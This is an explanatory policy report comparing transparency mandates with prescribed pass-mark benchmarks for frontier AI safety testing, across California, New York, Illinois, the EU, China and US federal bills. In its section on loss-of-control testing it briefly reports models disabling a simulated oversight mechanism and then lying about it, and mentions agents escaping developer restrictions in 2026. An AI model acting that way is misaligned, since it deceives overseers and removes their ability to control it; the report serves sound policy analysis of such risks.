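# Transparency mandates and prescribed benchmarks for frontier AI safety testing

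## What the two approaches require

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Several laws define them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before release, developers usually test these models for abilities that could help someone cause a disaster. Governments can make this testing a legal duty in two basic ways. A transparency mandate requires the developer to disclose its testing, the results or the policy behind them, but does not require a particular result. A prescribed benchmark is a test that a law or standard specifies, with a result the developer must reach.

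American states have so far favoured disclosure. California, New York and Illinois all have frontier AI laws that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI). In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking Senate leaders to have the government set binding standards, arguing that transparency alone will keep falling short.

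### What developers test for

Developers' safety policies cover a fairly short list of dangers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, compared the published policies of twelve developers. The policies most often covered AI that helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Many also cover chemical weapons, and several treat automated research as part of a wider worry about loss of control.

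A model's biological risk depends on how much it adds to what a person could do without it. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Developers test for this in two main ways. One is to compare the model's answers to questions with those of experts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The other is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with, say, only the internet. Since real weapons work could break national law or a treaty, researchers often substitute a harmless task, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, so even a careful uplift study measures help with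 weapons work only indirectly.

Cyber tests are closer to the real activity. A model can look for flaws in actual software, and in one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) found 77% of the flaws. Loss of control is the hardest of the three to test. It means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Evaluators can't stage that safely, so they test for abilities that could contribute to it, such as obtaining computing resources, copying itself to a new server, or getting around monitoring. In one laboratory study, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Based on evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities for a real loss of control.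 The incidents of 2026, in which agents escaped their developers' restrictions, came after that judgement.

### Tests and documents

An evaluation is any structured test of a model. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so anyone who has the tasks can rerun it and compare models. Uplift studies and red-teaming are evaluations but not benchmarks. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and search for weaknesses, changing tactics as they learn. Red-teaming can find failures that no fixed set of tasks covers, but the outcome depends on who is on the team, what tools they have and how many attempts they make, so it is hard to base a legal pass mark on it.

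Developers describe their safety testing in two kinds of document. The safety framework comes first and is the developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, which results trigger action and what the action is. It usually centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's survey had such thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a release. The system card is released with the model and reports the tests, the results and the safeguards. Under California's law, the equivalent document is called a transparency report.

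Getting from a test result to a decision takes judgement, because most thresholds are set in words, such as whether a model could "significantly help" a person with a basic technical background. The frameworks of xAI and Magic are exceptions, as they rely heavily on benchmark scores. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its tests had not definitively shown that the model crossed the relevant threshold for weapons, but the company applied its stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would show this. A regulator who wants a pass mark has to turn this sort of reasoning into a number, or at least into a finding that two examiners would reach from the same evidence.

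### Five questions

The simplest way to tell any two testing rules apart is to ask who chooses the test, who runs it, who sees the result, whether there is a pass mark, and what follows a failure. In their pure forms the two approaches give these answers:

| Question | Transparency mandate | Prescribed benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test? | The developer | The regulator or a standards body |
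| Who runs it? | The developer, or an evaluator it hires | The developer under fixed rules, an approved laboratory, or the government |
| Who sees the result? | The public, the regulator, or both | The regulator at least |
| Is there a pass mark? | Not in the law; the developer may set its own | Yes |
| What follows a failure? | Whatever the developer decides and explains; penalties are for missing or false disclosure | The developer may not release the model until it passes |

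Under a transparency mandate, the developer of an invented model called Heron picks a biology test, say 200 questions on fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong, on which virologists average 45%. Heron scores 62% with its safeguards switched off. The developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model beats the experts, so the company adds filters that block questions about dangerous pathogens. It then releases Heron with a system card containing the score, a description of the filters and its reasons for thinking the release acceptable. A regulator could penalise the company for hiding the test or misreporting the score, but not for the score itself. Under a pure transparency mandate, the regulator also could not object if the company had picked a different test on which Heron scored 30%.

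Under a prescribed benchmark, the regulator specifies the test, perhaps 300 questions that it keeps secret, and forbids the release of any model that scores above 50%. If Heron scores 58%, explaining its filters no longer helps the company, unless the rule gives credit for filters. The company has to change the model until it scores 50% or lower, or keep it off the market.

Unlike a car in a crash test, a model passes a dangerous-capability test by doing badly. A limit of 50% therefore means very little unless the rule also specifies how hard the tester must try to get a high score and whether the safeguards stay on. Heron might score 6% with its filters on, because they stop nearly every question, but it might score 70% with search tools and several attempts at each question. The effort to draw out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and only seven of the twelve policies in METR's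 survey covered it.

### Between the two ends

Most rules and proposals fall between these pure forms. They do not fit on a single scale, because a rule can be strict on one of the five questions and not address another.

The smallest step beyond pure disclosure is to require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. California requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, which gives some legal force to a threshold the company chose. The next step is for a law or code to set minimum contents for the framework. Developers who follow the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, define their own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Requiring an evaluation method goes a little further. The AI Act obliges providers of the most capable models to evaluate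 them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the Act gives little guidance on what such an evaluation should look like.

Other designs change who does the checking. In a compliance audit, which Illinois will require, an outsider establishes whether the developer followed the law and its own framework. An adequacy review is more demanding because the outsider judges whether the safeguards are good enough, whatever the framework promises. Governments can also sponsor testing. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new centre at Binghamton University, part of the state university system, that will evaluate advanced AI independently and help the state review companies' frameworks. The centre, rather than the developer, would then choose and run some of the tests, but this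 doesn't create a pass mark.

A release gate is close to the prescriptive end. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes to reach it in stages. Companies would first share their own test results, independent bodies would later run tests too, and eventually a regulator could use that evidence to decide whether to authorise a risky model. If the evidence fell short, the regulator could demand more tests, safeguards or training. This is not quite a prescribed benchmark, because the regulator would use judgement rather than apply a fixed score. The same is true of a Senate draft that would create a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, as reported by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A draft bill from Anthropic combines most of these elements. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety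 Bill to US lawmakers*, developers would test their models and disclose the findings, registered evaluators would assess them, and a judge could suspend a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of, for instance, more than $1 billion in damages. Because that threshold refers to predicted harm, someone would still have to decide which test results show such a risk.

Governments leave out the pass mark more often than any other part of a testing requirement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the countries in its sample had converged on requiring tests, but most had not addressed what would count as passing.

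### Public and confidential disclosure

A developer can disclose a result by publishing it, so that customers, investors, journalists and rival researchers can read it and react, or by filing it with a regulator, who may be the only outsider ever to see it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes public documents such as system cards from the private periodic reports that new rules in California, New York and the European Union require.

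New York's law requires both public and private disclosure. Large developers must publish their frameworks and transparency reports. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Private reporting is particularly useful for these models, which may do consequential work inside the company but have no outside customers to read a system card. It also suits results that would be dangerous to publish. A detailed account of which steps in making a pathogen a model helped with would be useful to both a regulator and an attacker, and developers sometimes withhold such results from publication.

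The drawback of confidential reporting is that nobody else can check whether the regulator understood the report or acted on it. Outside evaluations can fall between confidential reporting and public disclosure and serve the purpose of neither. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that these evaluations almost always run under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and that regulators and the public rarely see the terms. An independent expert may therefore test a model thoroughly but be unable to tell anyone what the test covered.

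### The regulator's problem

Whichever approach a regulator picks, it starts out knowing less than the companies it regulates. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who conducts the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) stresses that outsiders depend on whatever access the developer grants, and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing that access or facing legal threats. AI also advances faster than legislation. Bengio and colleagues report that in about a year, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete went from those that take a programmer under 10 minutes to those that take about half an hour, while a major law typically takes years to pass.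 Benchmarks also become less useful once most models score near the top, because the scores no longer distinguish between them. A regulator that writes a test into law early may lock in the wrong one, but waiting for good evidence may leave the public exposed in the meantime. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California responds by letting the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims.

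### What kinds of evidence exist

There is little direct evidence on whether either approach makes AI safer, since California's law took effect only in January 2026 and New York's does so in January 2027. Most of the available evidence is indirect. Economic theory can show when forced disclosure changes a company's conduct and when a required pass mark makes a product safer, given assumptions about what buyers notice and what regulators know, but it cannot establish that those assumptions hold for AI. Measurement studies can show whether a test score tracks the danger it is supposed to represent, which matters under either approach. Document studies count what developers put in their frameworks and system cards, which is a good way to find omissions but gives much weaker evidence of what a company did in practice.

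The firmest measurements of the effects of such rules come from other fields. Researchers have studied disclosure laws for pollution, drinking water, workplaces, restaurants, surgeons and clinical trials, and required tests for cars, buildings and banks. Where the data allow, they can compare conduct before and after a rule, or between places with and without it, and check whether products that pass a test are safer in use. It is debatable how far these findings apply to AI, because AI tests can go out of date within a year, unlike a kitchen inspector's checklist. Evidence from audits in other industries has the same limitation, and also raises the question of who pays the auditor. Case reports on the AI incidents of 2026 are another source of evidence. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a certain failure can happen, and sometimes to identify the test that missed it. But even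 many cases will not give a failure rate unless someone has also counted the models that went through the same tests and caused no trouble.

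## What current laws and bills require

American and European lawmakers have written extensive rules for testing frontier models, but hardly any of these rules set a result that a model must reach. China has set one, though for a test that mostly checks whether a chatbot produces forbidden content. The table applies the five questions to the main laws and to three proposals that would go further than current American laws.

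| Law or proposal | Who chooses the test? | Who runs it? | Who sees the result? | Is there a pass mark? | What follows a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | The developer | The developer; outside evaluators are optional | The public, in summary; the state, for models used internally | No, only the developer's own thresholds | Whatever the developer's framework promises; fines for breaking the framework |
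| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | The developer | The public and the state | No | As in California, with higher fines for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | The developer | The developer; an outsider audits compliance | The public and the state | No | The audit reports departures from the framework |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | The developer | The developer, with a yearly outside audit | The state, and the public in redacted form | No score, but a ban on "unreasonable risk" | No release |
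| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | The developer, within "state of the art" | The developer, often with outside evaluators; the Commission may run its own | Mainly the Commission | No | The Commission can demand fixes, restrict the model or recall it |
| China GB/T 45654-2025 (in force) | The standard fixes topics, sizes and method, but not the questions | The provider, an outside evaluator or the authorities | The authorities | Yes: 90% acceptable answers | A finding of non-compliance, which can hold up official filing |
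| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | The Energy Department | The Energy Department | The department and Congress | No | Nothing automatic; release depends on taking part |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | The developer, plus a licensed reviewer for the largest companies | Both | The public and the Commerce Department | No score; benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Corrective action; suspension if the danger is imminent |

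### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall only on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much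 the same form.

A large developer must publish a safety framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. The law does not set the thresholds, and a company that rarely hired outside evaluators could presumably comply by saying so. The company must follow its framework, and precise promises are easier to enforce than vague ones, but the company decides how precise to be. It may also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

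Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and a system card can serve as the report. Every developer must state information such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent of third-party involvement. They need not publish the test questions, the number of attempts or the computing budget, which an outsider would need to judge whether a low score is meaningful.

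Companies can also redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, but the law does not require them to send it to the state.

Developers must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If an AI agent escaped its restrictions and broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the incident would have to fit another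 category. The most likely one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and a company could dispute nearly every part of that description.

California exempts the incident reports from its public records law, along with the regular summaries that large developers send to the same office on the risks of using their models internally. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information.

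Violations of SB 53 carry fines of up to $1 million each, and only the state attorney general can sue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to publish a transparency report but would face no fine under this clause for failing to. For large developers, $1 million is a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model, so the threat of embarrassment or a whistleblower probably matters more than the fine. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger to the authorities.

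California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, and they did not claim that disclosure would be enough. The law still contains no general duty of care, because the state had already tried to impose one and failed.

### The ban that California rejected

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from weapons and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would also have needed a written safety protocol, the ability to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit.

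This rule would have restricted release without prescribing a benchmark. The developer would have picked the tests, and official guidance and lawsuits would mainly have defined "unreasonable". A company with a borderline result on a biology test would have had to guess how a judge might later view it. Supporters could answer that much of product safety law already works this way, and that a broad duty doesn't go out of date as a list of tests does.

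Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a risky setting. He then consulted a group of experts, and the legislature cited their report on frontier AI policy as a basis for SB 53. California thus moved from regulating how dangerous a model is to regulating what its developer discloses and whether the developer follows its stated commitments.

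New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the bill close to California's law. The remaining differences are mostly in enforcement. New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

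Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside compliance audit, but if a company's framework sets a high threshold for concern, a model can come close to that threshold and the company will still pass the audit.

### The European Union

The AI Act comes closer than any other Western law to a testing requirement backed by official power. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, belongs in that group. Under Article 55, these providers must evaluate their models (including through documented adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

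Article 55 calls for standardised protocols, but no official ones exist yet, and the Act leaves their content to later standards. Until those standards arrive, providers can rely on the Code of Practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, to show that they comply. Providers that do not follow the Code must show compliance in some other adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

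The safety chapter is much more specific than SB 53 about how to test. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must put real effort into elicitation and normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. They then compare the results with their own risk tiers, allowing a safety margin, and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable.

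Each signatory to the Code sets its own pass mark, so two companies could get identical results, reach opposite decisions and both comply. The Code also differs from the American laws in who sees the results. Signatories send the full framework and model report to the Commission's AI Office, and publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and require access to a model so that the Commission or independent experts it appoints can evaluate it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require safeguards, restrict the model's availability or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

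These powers make the European system considerably more than a disclosure rule. A provider can meet every disclosure requirement and still have to take its model off the market. The Commission makes that decision by judging the evidence, so providers can't look up in advance what score would lead to removal.

### China's pass mark

The Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets numerical requirements, while the Western laws use qualitative terms. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers generative AI services offered to the public. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

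The central requirement is that at least 90% of a model's sampled output be free of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations (such as infringing intellectual property), harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

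An appendix describes how to check this. The assessor needs three banks of questions and updates each at least once a month:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Required coverage | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | All 31 risks: 50 questions each for the values and discrimination risks, 20 each for the others | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 checked by software | At least 90% acceptable in both checks |
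| Questions to refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 values and discrimination risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions not to refuse | 500 | 20 for each type, including China's political system, beliefs, history and ethnic groups, and gender, age and health | 300 | At most 5% refused |

To pass with the smallest permitted samples, a model must give no more than 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions that call for refusal, and wrongly refuse no more than 15 of the 300 that don't.

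The over-refusal limit is the cleverest part of the design because, if the test only counted bad answers, a provider could pass by making the model refuse anything touching on politics or ethnicity. The third question bank covers those subjects, so the model has to distinguish dangerous questions from ordinary ones about the same subject. A specialised model may leave out subjects unrelated to its field, but it then has to refuse questions about them. A dangerous-capability test with a pass mark would have a similar problem with refusals, because the easiest way for a model to get a low score on biology questions is to refuse to answer them.

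The per-risk minimums in the first bank add up to 1,130 questions, so the test-writer can choose which risks the other 870 cover. The standard doesn't supply the questions, so a provider that builds its own bank could fill much of it with mild ones and score higher than a rival with a better-behaved model and a harder bank. The theory of pass marks addresses the statistical question of how much confidence a 90% result on such a sample deserves.

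The standard defines model-generated content as the model's output before any further processing. Read literally, the 90% requirement applies to the model alone, so a filter that catches bad answers afterwards does not count towards meeting it.

The "T" in "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory. The 90% requirement is in the main text, while the 95% and 5% refusal rates appear only in the appendix, under the heading "for reference". On refusals, the main text only requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to induce illegal content, and to answer all others.

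But a recommended standard can become close to compulsory if an approval depends on it. Under rules from 2023, providers of public AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people have to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. According to its introduction, the standard primarily targets these services and supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation. A provider that ignored the standard's numbers would have to convince officials some other way, which few would want to do. Under the appendix, a model that misses any one of the expected results on output safety is non-compliant on that item.

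CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how fast they release new versions. The drafting organisations included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, so some of the companies that have to pass the test helped write it. Their involvement could have made the test more practical or more lenient, and it is impossible to tell which from the text alone.

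The bigger limitation for frontier safety is that the listed risks are overwhelmingly about what a model's answers contain. A question about weapons might fall under "endangering national security" or the promotion of terrorism, but the standard doesn't measure whether the model could guide a novice through culturing a pathogen, find an unknown flaw in software or get around its developer's monitoring. A model capable of all three could still score 99% if its test answers avoided the listed content. The standard shows that a government can set a numerical pass mark for AI and attach it to an approval process, but it offers much less help with the harder job of setting one for catastrophic capabilities.

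### Federal proposals in the United States

Testing of frontier models remains voluntary at the federal level. A June 2026 executive order on AI security relies on companies choosing to give the government access to their models. It sets no binding pass mark, and a voluntary scheme could hardly impose one, because a developer who expected to fail could decline the test.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to join a Department of Energy testing programme and provide what the testers need. Developers could not release a system unless they complied. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as pre-market approval, which slightly overstates the bill's terms because release depends on taking part, not on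 achieving a particular test result.

A pass mark might come later. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the test results, including those on self-replication, scheming and potential use as a weapon. There is a good case for this order, because officials would see how models perform before they wrote a number into law. But for at least a year, a model could show alarming capabilities on the government's own test and still go on sale. The Senate draft with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models would close that gap, but it too relies on official judgement rather than a fixed score.

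The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed machinery of any federal bill. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to Rep. Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It sorts companies into three tiers, each with all the duties of the one below:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
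|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Published framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, reports on internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Continuing review by a licensed independent verification organisation |

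The lower two tiers mostly extend the state model and fill some of California's gaps. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires companies to report stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody gets hurt. A company that redacts a public document must send the full version to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a $1 million fine could become $30 million in a month.

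For the largest companies, the licensed reviewer would have to judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. A company can fail this standard, but it is much less precise than a benchmark. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million, and a company with more than $5 billion in revenue could easily claim larger benefits. A reviewer who used this calculation might approve nearly everything, while one who gave extra weight to mass deaths could reject the same model on the same test results.

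The under secretary could prescribe tests through the licensing rules. To get a licence, a reviewer must submit a plan that lists its benchmarks, metrics and methods and explains how it will keep them up to date. The under secretary decides whether the plan is adequate and writes minimum requirements for all assessments. The under secretary could probably use those requirements to impose a common test with a common score, and replace it later without new legislation.

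Only the commerce secretary could stop a model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a reviewer who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one. Renewing the suspension would require a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day. If a model had inadequate safeguards but posed no imminent catastrophic risk, the company would get a list of corrections instead.

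The bill's fate depends as much on how it treats state laws as on its testing rules. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, Trahan released a new summary on 19 November. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that under this version federal law would be a floor and more protective state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the redraft would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build new models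 with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan had not yet released the full text.

These accounts of the redraft mention no numerical pass mark. The original bill went to committee in July and will lapse with the current Congress in early January unless both houses pass it first. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm overview, reports bipartisan interest in mandatory frameworks for frontier developers but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

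Anthropic's draft bill, which would let a judge suspend a model on evidence of imminent danger, has been criticized as milder than a compromise from July. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, finds it stronger than the FRONTIER Act on transparency and on overriding state law, but weaker on enforcement. He also quotes Charlie Bullock, who is more sympathetic and thinks there may be a reason to limit rulemaking and shutdown powers, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them. Letting officials set the pass mark carries this risk, while a fixed score may be crude but is harder to manipulate against one company.

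The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without an act of Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state ones. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission lacks that authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

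### The constitutional limit on forced disclosure

American transparency mandates, unlike European and Chinese rules, are vulnerable to challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. Courts are fairly lenient toward laws that require a business to state purely factual and uncontroversial information about its product, such as a list of ingredients. If a law compels opinions on contested subjects, courts may apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

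*X Corp. v. Bonta* shows that courts may limit what transparency laws can require. A California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they handled such posts. X, formerly Twitter, sued, and in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the reports probably compelled the company to give its views on controversial political questions and that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

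A month before the *X Corp.* ruling, the same court ruled in *NetChoice v. Bonta* against a California law that made online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful material. This may be the more worrying precedent for AI transparency mandates, because the businesses had to write down their own view of a risk and how they would reduce it, much as a frontier developer does in a safety framework. The court ruled against the requirement even though the reports would have been confidential and given to the state only on request.

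If a company challenged SB 53, a court would probably judge each required disclosure separately. A release date or a test score is a fact about a product, but an assessment of whether a model could contribute to 50 deaths contains a good deal of opinion, and a company might argue that the state was forcing it to denounce its own work. California could reply that a model's skill at laboratory work is a technical matter, unlike the definition of hate speech, and that preventing mass casualties is about as compelling as a government interest can be. The state's case for requiring test scores looks strong, but its case for requiring predictions of harm looks less certain.

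California has so far prevailed in the first court test of an AI disclosure law. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal district court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The ruling is preliminary, and even a final victory for the state would only partly help SB 53, because that law's disclosures concern catastrophic risk, a less factual subject than training data.

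The federal bill has the same problem. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the FRONTIER Act, warns that courts might strike down the act's transparency sections, and calls displacing state laws with them "a bold bet." Trahan's switch to a floor reduces this risk, but the remaining state laws would be open to the same challenge.

A prescribed benchmark would largely avoid the compelled-speech argument, because it restricts the release of a product and does not require the company to express a view. But it could still raise a First Amendment problem if it judged a model by the opinions in its answers. An American copy of the Chinese test that marked models down for harming the national image would almost certainly be unconstitutional. A test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent would be much easier to defend.

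## Theory: when forced disclosure changes what companies do

One of the best-known results in the economics of disclosure suggests that, under the right conditions, disclosure laws may be unnecessary. A company with good news about its product will publish it. Buyers will then suspect any company that publishes nothing, which pushes companies with mediocre news to publish too. A transparency mandate mostly matters where those conditions fail.

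### The unravelling argument

Suppose five developers sell models with safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest. Each developer knows its own score but buyers don't, and buyers pay whatever they believe the score to be. If all five keep silent, buyers pay each of them the average, which is 3. The developer with a 5 would do better by publishing its score, and once it does, the average of the others drops to 2.5. Now the developer with a 4 has a reason to publish, followed by the developers with a 3 and then a 2.

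| Scores of the silent developers | What buyers pay a silent developer | What the best of them would get by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing, and by then its silence gives it away. Economists call this unravelling.

The argument works even without competition. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows this with a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller can be vague about the number inside but can't lie. If the label says "at least six", a sensible buyer assumes exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. The seller therefore gains nothing from being vague. In this model, a law requiring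 disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker, such as a customer or regulator. The decision-maker's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means treating anything missing as very bad news. The interested party's best response is to reveal everything.

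For unravelling to go all the way, several things have to be true:

- The seller knows its quality, and buyers know that it knows.
- Buyers can check what the seller publishes, or the law reliably punishes lies.
- Publishing the information costs very little, and so does understanding it.
- Buyers notice when information is missing and assume the worst.
- Buyers agree on which results are better and will pay more for them.

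None of these fits AI safety testing well. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Patients can't verify the claim, and explaining the evidence to them might take four years of medical school. A developer's claim that its model poses no unreasonable risk has the same problem. For products that are hard to describe, Grossman's solution is a warranty. This works for cars because drivers can tell when a car breaks down without knowing how it was built, but no AI developer could honour a warranty against a pandemic.

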